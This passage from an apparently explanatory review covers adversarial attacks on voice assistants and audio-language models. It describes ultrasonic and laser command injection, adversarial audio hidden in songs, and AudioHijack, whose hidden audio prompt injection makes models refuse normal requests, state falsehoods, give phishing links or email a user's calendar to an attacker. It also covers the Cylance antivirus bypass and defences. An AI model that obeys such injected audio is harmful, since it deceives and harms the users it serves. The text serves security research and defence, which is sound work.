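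|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

The stronger beam did not have a shorter range. For safety, the researchers tested it in a corridor only 50 metres long.

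The researchers also ran a more realistic test from a bell tower. They used a 5-milliwatt laser to send a command through a closed double-glazed window to a Google Home 75 metres away. The device stood upright on a windowsill, as it might in someone's home.

Light can't get round a wall or a sofa as sound can, and the attacker normally has to hit the microphone's tiny opening. Phones are harder targets because people move them and because attacking them takes a more powerful laser. The victim may also see the laser spot, notice the device light up or hear its reply. An infrared laser is invisible, but the researchers tested one only at 30 centimetres.

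### VRIFLE changes what the user says

DolphinAttack and LightCommands work best when nobody is speaking to the assistant. A user who notices a strange response can cancel the command. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wanted to change the user's own command while the user was speaking.

Simply playing an ultrasonic command over the user's voice did not work. When the two overlapped, the recogniser got about 96% of the characters in the attacker's command wrong, compared with 11% when it received the ultrasonic command alone.

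The researchers' attack, VRIFLE, instead transmits an adversarial perturbation, a sound that an optimisation program has designed to make the recogniser produce a chosen text. The program looks for a sound *d* that minimises the average of

*L*(*f*(*x* + *h*(*d*) + *n*), *y*)

over many recordings *x* of people speaking. The function *h* describes how ultrasonic transmission changes the sound, *n* is noise, *f* is the recogniser, *y* is the attacker's text, and *L* measures how far the result is from that text. A second sound makes the recogniser ignore whatever the user says next, including an attempt to correct the command.

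An audible attack has to keep *d* quiet, but ultrasound removes that limit. A simulation tested VRIFLE on 29,150 recordings that the program had not used. When *d* could be as loud as the format allowed, VRIFLE turned 18,946 of them (65%) into "open the door". With a fifth of that amplitude, it changed only 649.

In tests with real ultrasound, the researchers played 40 spoken commands three times at each distance. VRIFLE succeeded every time from 1 to 9 metres and 88.7% of the time at 10 metres. The smaller set of commands may partly explain why these results were better than the simulated ones.

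Li and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech2, a recogniser whose parameters they had, rather than a commercial assistant. They recorded the sound with real phones and then gave the recordings to the recogniser. They also designed each perturbation for a particular recording device. One made for a Xiaomi phone succeeded 94.2% of the time on a Google phone but only 31.7% on an iPhone 14 Pro. They acknowledge that a comparable attack without access to the model remains unsolved.

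### SUAD sends ultrasound through a table

Objects on a table can block ultrasound travelling through the air. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by attaching a transmitter to the underside of the table, which sends vibrations through the table to a phone lying on it.

In a solid, different frequencies travel at different speeds, so parts of the command that were sent together arrive at different times. SUAD estimates where the phone is from the sound it makes when the victim puts it down. A neural network then generates a command that compensates for the distance and the table's material. It also imitates the victim's voice, using a recording of only two or three seconds.

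The researchers tested SUAD on six phones, including the iPhone 13 and Samsung Galaxy S24. Its median success rate was above 89.8% for activating the assistant and above 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command. SurfingAttack, an earlier method that did not compensate for the table, had a median activation rate of no more than 74%. SUAD still worked half the time at 158 centimetres through wood and 113 centimetres through fibreboard.

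These figures are for an attacker who has already hidden equipment under the victim's table and recorded the victim's voice. The researchers had also trained their system on the same table materials they used in the tests.

Their defence makes the phone's loudspeaker constantly emit a quiet, high-frequency signal that has little effect on normal speech recognition. During an ultrasonic attack, the attack's carrier mixes with this signal in the microphone and produces interference that spoils the command. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts with SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack, and users could still activate the assistant.

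None of these attacks was designed to overcome the defence, so an attacker who knows about it might do better. Families might also object to a phone that constantly emits the signal, which is centred on 18 kHz. Zhang's team avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them.

### Microphone faults, model errors and missing checks

DolphinAttack, LightCommands and SUAD exploit a fault in the hardware. The recogniser correctly transcribes the speech-like signal it receives, so making the recogniser more accurate would not help. An accidental activation is a model error, because the microphone records the sound properly but the software mistakes it for the wake word. VRIFLE exploits both weaknesses. The microphone converts the ultrasound into a signal the recogniser can process, and the recogniser then produces the wrong text.

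Manufacturers can build microphones that suppress ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus as a phone that resists ultrasonic commands well. An opaque barrier inside the microphone could block a laser while letting sound pass around it. Neither change helps people who keep their old devices.

Software can also look for signs of an attack. Zhang's team trained a classifier to distinguish recordings of ordinary speech from commands recovered from ultrasound. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but they contained only the words "Hey Siri" in synthetic voices. A later detection method, LipRead, was only 45% accurate against the VRIFLE attack, and 31% after the attackers adapted to it.

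Devices can also detect these attacks by comparing the signals from several microphones. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, so its strength differs more from one microphone to the next. EarArray used this difference to detect inaudible commands with 99% accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). A narrow laser beam is even easier to distinguish in principle because it reaches only one microphone, but Sugawara and colleagues controlled a Google Home from 10 metres away with a laser flashlight whose beam covered the whole device.

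Checking the speaker's voice helps against broadcasts and careless attackers, but SUAD shows that it offers little protection once someone has a short recording of the owner. The assistant could also ask a simple random question before acting on a sensitive command. Sugawara's team recommends this for cases where the attacker cannot hear the device, such as an attack through a closed window, but it would slow down every sensitive command, such as opening the garage door. Alternatively, the assistant could ask the owner to confirm the command on their phone, which would not depend on the microphone.

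### No documented criminal case

In these papers, researchers attacked devices under conditions they controlled. None of the papers documents a criminal using ultrasound or a laser against a voice assistant. Burger King deliberately triggered speakers in strangers' homes with its advertisement, but did so for publicity.

An owner might not recognise such an attack, since it could appear in the assistant's log as an ordinary request. But a criminal would have to get close to the device, have a clear view of it or hide equipment nearby. Even then, the criminal would usually reach only one household at a time, whereas a spammer can send the same message to millions.

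## Ordinary-sounding audio that models take as a command

An attacker can hide a command in an ordinary recording, such as a song, a video or the audio of a meeting, which the victim then plays or uploads. The attacker therefore does not need an ultrasonic transmitter or a laser near the victim's home. The microphone works normally, and the attack exploits a weakness in the model that interprets the sound.

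### Noise that phones recognised as speech

A speech recogniser discards much of the sound it receives. Before looking for words, it cuts the sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds and keeps only a few numbers describing the strongest frequencies in each. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) used this to make commands that phones would recognise but people would struggle to understand. Their program reduced a spoken command to these numbers and then turned them back into sound, which removed many of the details that people rely on. In this black-box attack on Google's recogniser, the researchers adjusted the program by trial and error until a phone still recognised the command but they could no longer understand it.

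Researchers played three commands to a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 in a conference room, from a loudspeaker about three metres away. Other loudspeakers played background noise, such as that of a casino or shopping mall. Online workers separately wrote down what they heard in the recordings.

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, distorted version | People, normal version | People, distorted version |
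|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Overall, the phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands and people understood 41%. Almost everyone understood the distorted "call 911", which the researchers had thought was unintelligible. Someone who already knows the phrase is a poor judge of whether others will recognise it, so an attacker would need to test it on strangers. A phone's owner might hear the command only once and would probably understand less than the online workers, who could replay each recording and earned a bonus for correct answers.

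Carlini and colleagues also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters they had. They found that the length of each speech sound hardly affected Sphinx's recognition, though it matters to human listeners. Their program therefore shortened each sound to about four frames instead of the usual dozen or so. The resulting files worked when the researchers fed them directly to Sphinx but failed through a loudspeaker, which could not reproduce their sudden spikes. The program corrected for this by repeatedly playing, recording and adjusting the sound. Making one command took 32 hours.

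Sphinx recognised that command in 82 of 100 plays, from half a metre away in an almost silent room. People transcribed it correctly in only one of 377 attempts. In another test, the researchers placed the distorted command between two normal spoken phrases, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. The others apparently took it for noise. Strange noise from a loudspeaker can still attract attention, so later researchers tried to hide commands in sounds that people expect to hear.

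### Changing a recording as little as possible

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, started with a normal recording and looked for the smallest change that would make a recogniser output a phrase of their choice. Their target was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open-source neural network. They had its parameters and solved this problem:

minimise ‖*d*‖² + *c* · *ℓ*(*x* + *d*, *t*), where the loudness of *d* relative to *x* is at most *τ*

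*x* is the recording, *d* is the change and *t* is the chosen phrase. The first term keeps the change small. The second, *ℓ*, measures how unlikely the recogniser is to output the phrase, and *c* sets the weight of this term. The program follows the gradient through the whole recogniser, back to the numbers that make up the sound. Once it finds a change that works, it lowers the limit *τ* and tries again, until it can't find a quieter one.

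Calculating *ℓ* is harder for speech than for images, because the recogniser does not choose from a short list of answers. DeepSpeech splits each second into 50 frames and gives every letter a probability in each frame, along with a "blank" that stands for no new letter. It then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so many different sequences produce the same phrase. The probability of a phrase is the sum over all of them:

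Pr(*t*) = Σ (product of the probabilities of each frame's symbol), over all sequences that reduce to *t*

*ℓ*(*x* + *d*, *t*) = −log Pr(*t*)

Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the letter "a" has a probability of 20% and the blank 80%. Three sequences reduce to "a": the letter twice, the letter then a blank, and a blank then the letter. Together they have a probability of 4% + 16% + 16% = 36%, so the recogniser outputs nothing, which has a probability of 64%. If the attacker raises the letter's probability to 60% in both frames, the total for "a" rises to 84%.

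Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public collection and chose ten wrong phrases for each. They altered the recordings so that the model's output matched the chosen phrase exactly every time. The average change measured −31 decibels relative to the recording, so its peak was about 1/35 as high as the recording's. One example took about an hour to make on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when ten were made at once.

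The method also worked on recordings without speech. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen phrase required a louder change, averaging −20 decibels, or a tenth of the music's peak. Hiding speech was easier, because changes quieter than −45 decibels were enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing. The same technique could therefore keep someone's words out of an automatic transcript.

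In these laboratory attacks, the researchers gave the altered files directly to the recogniser. The examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Carlini and Wagner measured how loud the changes were but did not test whether listeners noticed them. They published the recordings so that readers could judge for themselves.

### Commands in songs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, wanted an attack that could spread through music and still work through a loudspeaker. They altered songs so that Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, would recognise commands such as "open the front door" in them. Their program identified the sequence of speech sounds that Kaldi needed to recognise the command, then adjusted the song until Kaldi detected that sequence. The song's own sounds and the added changes together produced the match, and the attack failed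 when the researchers played the changes without the song.

CommanderSong combined 12 commands with 26 songs to make more than 200 altered files, and Kaldi recognised the commands in all of them. To prepare for loudspeakers, the researchers added random noise during the optimisation so that the command would survive small distortions. They then played songs containing two of the commands from 1.5 metres away, recorded them with an iPhone 6S and gave the recordings to Kaldi. The success rate was between 60% and 96%, depending on the command and loudspeaker. This rate is the share of the command's words that Kaldi recognised, not the share of plays that produced the full command.

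The loudspeaker version also needed much larger changes. Their power was about 70% of the song's, compared with less than 4% in the files for direct use.

Yuan and colleagues asked 204 people to listen to songs containing hidden commands. About 65% thought the loudspeaker versions sounded abnormal, but 40% blamed the loudspeaker or compared the noise to a radio, and only about 2% thought it came from the song itself. Nobody identified any word of the commands. A hidden command can therefore add audible noise, as long as listeners can think of a harmless explanation for it.

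The altered songs also worked on some recognisers other than Kaldi. iFLYTEK, a popular Chinese speech recognition service, always recognised "open the door" and "good night". It was less reliable with "airplane mode on", which scored 66% on its online transcription service and failed completely on its phone app. None of the songs the researchers tried worked on DeepSpeech. The researchers also put "open the door" in a YouTube video and a simulated radio broadcast. The iFLYTEK app recognised it in both cases, though the video worked only within half a metre. The app is for dictation, so it displayed the words but did not act on them.

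In 2020 researchers successfully attacked commercial devices and speech services, including Google's Cloud Speech-to-Text, with a black-box method called Devil's Whisper. When they used a substitute model alone, only 25% of attacks transferred to one of Google's speech models, whereas similar attacks on image recognition services had transferred more than 90% of the time. This made commercial speech recognisers harder to attack than earlier results on open-source models might suggest.

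### What rooms, loudspeakers and compression do

When someone plays an altered recording aloud, the microphone receives something like

*y* = *h* ∗ (*x* + *d*) + *n*

where *x* + *d* is the altered recording, *n* is background noise and *h* describes the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. The symbol ∗ means that the microphone picks up many delayed and weakened copies of the sound as it bounces off the walls. Loudspeakers and microphones also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. People understand speech despite all this, and recognisers learn to do so too. But the attacker has tuned *d* to one exact waveform, so even a slight distortion can spoil it.

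The usual solution is to optimise the change for many possible rooms at once. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes a program that simulated more than 700 rooms. At each step it added up the gradients for all the rooms, which favours changes that work in most of them. It also simulated the typical frequency response of loudspeakers and microphones.

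A change that has to work under many conditions usually needs to be louder. Carlini and Wagner needed about 10 decibels more to withstand slight random noise, and about 15 decibels more to withstand MP3 compression. If the change started at their average of −31 decibels, adding 15 decibels would raise its peak from about 1/35 to about 1/6 of the recording's peak.

Results in real rooms vary widely. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks that worked in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office without the attacker knowing anything about the room in advance. They worked best in the lecture room, even though it had the most reverberation. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports far worse results in an office. Attacks that had done well in simulation never produced the exact phrase until the researchers narrowed down how long sound lingered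 in the room. Even then, the success rate was 8.4%, and nearly half of the successes came from two of the 50 audio files, which worked every time.

In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have too often left acoustics out of their tests. They combined real-world tests with a fast simulator and ran more than 8 million evaluations. Taking acoustics into account raised the word error rates of two widely used recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec, by up to 94.5% in relative terms, so an error rate of 20% could rise to about 39%. Word error rate measures how badly a recogniser garbles speech, not how often it outputs a command chosen by the attacker.

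Tests that ignore acoustics can overstate or understate the threat. A file that always works when fed directly to a model may fail when played in a room, while an attacker who plans for the room's acoustics may do more damage than a simple test suggests. Distance also complicates claims that an attack is stealthy, because a sound may be obvious next to the loudspeaker but faint at the victim's phone. Cullen and colleagues propose measuring how noticeable a sound is at its source separately from how well it works at the victim's device.

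More recent attacks are often designed to imitate everyday sounds rather than to be inaudible. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes short sounds based on recordings of the environment and tests them in an office, an apartment and a car. Listeners found them less natural than genuine recordings but did not rate them as clearly artificial. As with the altered songs, people may notice such a sound without suspecting an attack.

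### AudioHijack: taking over an assistant through a recording

A speech recogniser produces only text, whereas an audio-language model takes sound directly as input, answers questions about it and may also call tools, such as web search or email. A user might give it a recording of a meeting and ask for a summary. If someone else made or edited the recording, it can carry a prompt injection, just as an email from a stranger can.

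*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind called AudioHijack. In the threat model, the attacker can alter the recording but cannot see or change the user's typed or spoken request. The attacker also has the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, which is realistic for many audio-language models because their developers publish the parameters.

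Mixing a spoken instruction into the recording would be simpler, but the user might hear it. AudioHijack instead makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker has chosen. For example, the model might start by agreeing to look up the user's calendar and email it to someone. It then continues from its own words and may carry out the action as if the user had asked for it. The program looks for an altered recording that minimises

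*L* = *L*<sub>answer</sub> + *αL*<sub>sound</sub> + *βL*<sub>attention</sub>

*L*<sub>answer</sub> measures how unlikely the model is to give the chosen answer. *L*<sub>sound</sub> measures how much the recording differs from a version with natural reverberation. *L*<sub>attention</sub> is a penalty applied when the model attends too little to the recording, and *α* and *β* weight the last two terms.

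A change optimised for one request may fail when the user asks for something else, so the program averages *L*<sub>answer</sub> over many requests, 100 in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues also noticed that attacks failed when the model attended mostly to the user's request. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the input influences the next word. *L*<sub>attention</sub> therefore adds a penalty whenever the recording's average share of attention falls below a set level. In tests on one model, Mistral's Voxtral Mini, attacks trained on a single request without this penalty often failed on new ones. Attacks trained on many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time, and the attention penalty raised their success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points.

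Some audio-language models replace each moment of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change the sound. AudioHijack gets around this by calculating the gradient as if the model had used a weighted mixture of codes, but it still uses the real codes when checking the model's answers.

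**Changes that resemble an echo.** Adding a separate sound to a recording tends to produce a faint electronic hiss. AudioHijack instead splits the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and gives each a slightly different echo. It starts with the echo of a real room and adjusts that echo until the attack works. The result should sound like a recording made in a room with a little reverberation.

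### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on 13 publicly available models, using 15-second recordings and requests that they had not used in training. They tried to make the models misbehave in six ways: claiming that the recording was silent or that the model couldn't hear, refusing a normal request, stating falsehoods, giving the user a phishing link, adopting a strange persona, and misusing tools.

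The attacks succeeded between 79% and 96% of the time on average, depending on what the attacker wanted. Both ends of this range come from tool misuse, which the researchers could test on only three models. Success was highest when they forced the exact text of a tool call to run a chosen web search, and lowest when the model had to look up the calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, average success across all 13 models was between 84% and 94%.

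SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Its list of sound codes has 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,300 for similar models, so the attacker probably had fewer ways to influence it. The 13 models tested were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest assistants.

The attack became weaker when the altered passage was a small part of a long recording. Chen and colleagues tested this on the smallest model, Gemma-3n, with an attack that made the model claim it could not hear. A 15-second passage worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording but only 58% in a ten-minute one. Extending the passage to 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%. An attacker targeting a long meeting recording would therefore probably have to alter more of it.

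### Tests on commercial agents

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from the French company Mistral. The table shows how often the intended misbehaviour occurred:

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
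| Refuses a normal request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers optimised the recordings for the first two agents on public versions of the same models. For Voxtral Small, they used recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which processes sound in the same way but uses a different language model. The lower rates in the last column, especially for phishing links, show that the attack is less precise when the substitute model is less similar to the target.

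For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues chose 50 attempts that had already succeeded on their own computers, so these percentages are probably higher than the chance that a newly made recording would work. The researchers also supplied the tool definitions themselves, so the test did not involve a real customer's calendar or mailbox. The results are still strong evidence that an attack developed on a public model can work on a commercial service. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

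People can hear AudioHijack's altered recordings, which are meant to sound ordinary. The researchers sent them to the commercial agents as files through the developer interface, and did not play them to a phone or smart speaker. Press descriptions of AudioHijack as an inaudible attack on voice assistants are therefore misleading.

The study had no human listeners, so it is less certain that the recordings sound ordinary than the word "imperceptible" in its title suggests. By its acoustic measurements, the changes had about a thousandth of the recording's power. But Chen and colleagues compared the recording with a version that already had natural reverberation, so the figure leaves out the echo. A listener who knew the original might notice the echo, but someone hearing the recording for the first time would have little reason to find it suspicious.

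### Playing an attack to an audio-language model

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested playing the sound through a loudspeaker, a step that AudioHijack left out. They made short bursts of noise for Qwen2-Audio, a public model whose parameters they had. When they gave the model the noise as a file, it always produced the text they had chosen, including a request to send money. They then played noise through the loudspeaker of an HP Chromebook, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

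The attack never worked without preparation for the loudspeaker. Success rose to 70% when the program shifted the noise in time and randomly removed frequency bands during optimisation, and to 100% when it also added random background noise. No combination worked without removing frequency bands. The attack also succeeded when the model had instructions to ignore background noise.

The 100% score comes from ten answers the model generated with different random settings, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work in other rooms or at other distances. The researchers confirm a perfect score only for the phrase "Hey Qwen", and the model only wrote that phrase. They acknowledge that a real assistant might have a separate wake-word detector or require a password before sending money. Nobody was speaking during the test, and the attack used noise instead of an ordinary recording.

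In AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues hid commands in ordinary-sounding recordings. The commands worked even when the attacker didn't know what the user would ask, but the models received the recordings as files. In the Chromebook test, Sadasivan and colleagues played their audio through a loudspeaker, but it did not have to sound natural or compete with a user's request. Neither study shows that a song playing in a room could make a commercial assistant send an email.

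*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use by playing the attack and normal speech at the same time. The attack could work at every distance tested, though it generally weakened as the loudspeaker moved away. In some set-ups it also worked when the loudspeaker did not point directly at the microphone.

### Defences against altered recordings

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. The simplest was to warn the model about hidden instructions and show it examples. For most kinds of misbehaviour, this reduced the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points. They had not optimised the recordings to overcome the warning, so an attacker who prepared for it might do better.

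They also asked the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. If 10 out of 10,000 recordings contained an attack, it would catch about three and raise about 400 false alarms. It was almost useless against false refusals and claims of not hearing, because these look like answers a model might normally give.

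Another approach is to alter the sound before the model receives it. In the Chromebook test, the attack failed completely when the recording's sample rate was changed by 20% or when the recording was passed through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound. Ordinary noise reduction worked only at its strongest setting. Sadasivan and colleagues, who had included shifts in time in their own optimisation, warn that attackers could do the same with such processing.

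AudioHijack may be harder to remove this way because its changes resemble an echo. Chen and colleagues tried to detect it by altering each recording slightly, using methods such as resampling and filtering, and measuring how much the model's output changed. This did little better than guessing. They tested only detection, so the result does not show whether the same processing would have stopped the attack.

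Monitoring the model's attention worked much better. AudioHijack has to draw attention away from the user's request, and a simple classifier learned to recognise the resulting pattern. It found 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The 98% figure would be lower in everyday use, where nearly all recordings are harmless. This method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so the company that runs the model would have to provide it.

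The researchers then adapted the attack to draw less of the model's attention. The classifier found only 69% of these attacks, and 90% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The change lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points, a fairly small loss.

In the tool tests, the calendar theft succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini, compared with 95% on another model, Ultravox, partly because Voxtral Mini often asked the user for confirmation before it sent an email. Voxtral Mini was not following a fixed rule, so an attacker might find a recording that makes it skip the question. As with assistants that read email, a confirmation rule in the surrounding software would be more dependable.

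## How often real attackers use these methods

Many attacks on speech models and file identifiers depend on gradients, but the manipulation that companies have reported outside the laboratory, such as paid links, white text and campaigns of false "not spam" reports in Gmail, needed none. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the usual pattern, and that companies have given defences against adversarial examples a low priority because simple tactics are enough for real attackers.

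### What confused a phishing detector

The researchers, who presented the work at a conference in February 2023, first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system recognises phishing websites, partly by checking how closely they look like genuine ones. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to sort them.

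Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others to try to work out why the detector had trouble with them. The most common features were an unusual style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20), and 13 pages had no logo. Phishers have used such tricks for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks trouble a modern detector, but weaker evidence that no attackers use better methods. Two people inferred the tactics from the pages, and a blurry logo may only mean that the phisher copied it carelessly. The sample would also miss well-optimised pages, because the detector would confidently classify them as harmless and never send them to the experts.

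A phishing page that gets past the detector must still deceive a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this by asking 470 people to judge a mixture of genuine and phishing pages. Participants recognised pages from the company's data more often than ordinary phishing pages, so a trick that confuses the detector can also reduce the number of victims. Three of the four alterations that the researchers made themselves, such as a new background image, did not make phishing pages easier to recognise. The fourth was added typos, and participants recognised those pages more than 80% of the time. All the participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people at home would probably do worse.

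### Queries, time and money

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated test queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system combines results from several layers and gives its verdict after a delay. A spammer who probes such a system word by word, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did, may not learn which message caused a block or whether a model was involved.

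Their other case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than optimisation algorithms. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, yet research papers usually judge an attack's efficiency by the number of queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

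### Attacks that nobody needs

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had already criticised research on defences, in which well over fifty papers assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Papers often mentioned subtle alterations to a stop sign that deceive a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detection, and their viewers put up with the worse picture.

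The paper exempts older research on spam and malware from this criticism, but the criticism does apply to some voice attacks. Disguising a command is worthwhile only if someone listening would otherwise become suspicious and the assistant doesn't reveal the attack by answering aloud.

An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this easier, so their value depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a defence adds *a* to the error rate on ordinary inputs and takes *b* off the error rate on attacked ones. If a share *p* of all inputs are attacks, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

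*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Adversarial training lowered Magika's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. If it had stopped half of all attacks, it would have reduced total errors only where attacks made up more than 3.8% of files. If a missed attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share would fall to 0.04%. Gilmer and colleagues give a real example from image recognition, where one defended model was preferable only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Nobody can judge whether such a defence is worthwhile for a working product without knowing the attack rate.

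Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought the overall number of errors mattered less for security than whether an attacker could easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models.

### The Cylance bypass

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a highly repeatable error in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge programs. The researchers said they were not AI experts.

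The researchers turned on detailed logging and found that the product recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. Because the model was on the customer's own computer, they could reverse-engineer the software around it and write a small program that called the scoring function directly, which let them test files as often as they liked. The model used 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in a file. A separate mechanism made exceptions for certain families of programs, including an online game, and the researchers guessed that the model itself might also favour that game. They bought it, extracted its text and added the text to the end of a well-known hacking tool. The tool still ran, and its score rose from −852 to +999.

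About 60 kilobytes of the text was enough. Skylight reported that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives the success rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. Either rate would be high enough for a criminal who can check each file before sending it.

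Skylight's bypass was a good-word attack on an antivirus program, and it supports both sides of the gradient debate. Skylight calculated no gradients and changed nothing in the malware's code. But it had to take a commercial product apart to find the text that worked, which is a form of white-box access that the usual picture of a guessing attacker leaves out. The attack became easy only once the text was known. CERT/CC warned that even unsophisticated attackers could then add it to any program.

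Cylance issued a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight announced the bypass. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. CERT/CC expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside it. In September, Skylight reported that the home edition was still vulnerable.

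### Why the missing evidence is hard to interpret

The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", is firmer than its conclusion. In their conference slides, they write of this claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call for forensic methods that could recognise an optimised input after an attack.

Successful evasion attacks are hard to count because they often go unnoticed. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months, which was possible only because recipients had noticed and reported them. A company could instead inspect a random sample of delivered mail, but it would probably miss rare attacks. If one message in 100,000 were an optimised attack, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90% of the time.

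Optimised attacks may also have become easier since 2022. When a company publishes its model's parameters, as Google did with Magika, attackers can compute gradients without taking a product apart. Automation could shorten the study that Skylight did by hand. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) describes an AI agent that works in a loop to map the detection methods of a commercial security product. That was a security company's experiment, though, and automation also helps attackers who use simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part was always building a tool whose attacks vary enough to have no obvious feature in common, not the optimisation.

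Automated attacks can also work without gradients. In response to the gradient debate, Nasr and colleagues consider an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. This is much the same search as one that uses gradients, but it chooses candidates less efficiently. An investigator who saw only the finished file might not be able to tell which method produced it.

Recent papers have not settled how often real attackers use these methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It cites Apruzzese's group for this, so it should not count as a separate finding. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* supports the sceptics more directly. Published attacks on image classifiers have reported success rates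 above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the paper found such attacks less effective against live cloud services.

The known attempts by criminals to attack models seem to take little effort. Check Point Research describes a malware sample, uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025, that contained a prompt injection for AI tools that analyse malware. Writing a prompt injection takes far less effort than optimising a file to evade detection. The upload doesn't show that anyone used the sample against a victim, since its author may only have been testing it.

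### What practitioners know and fear

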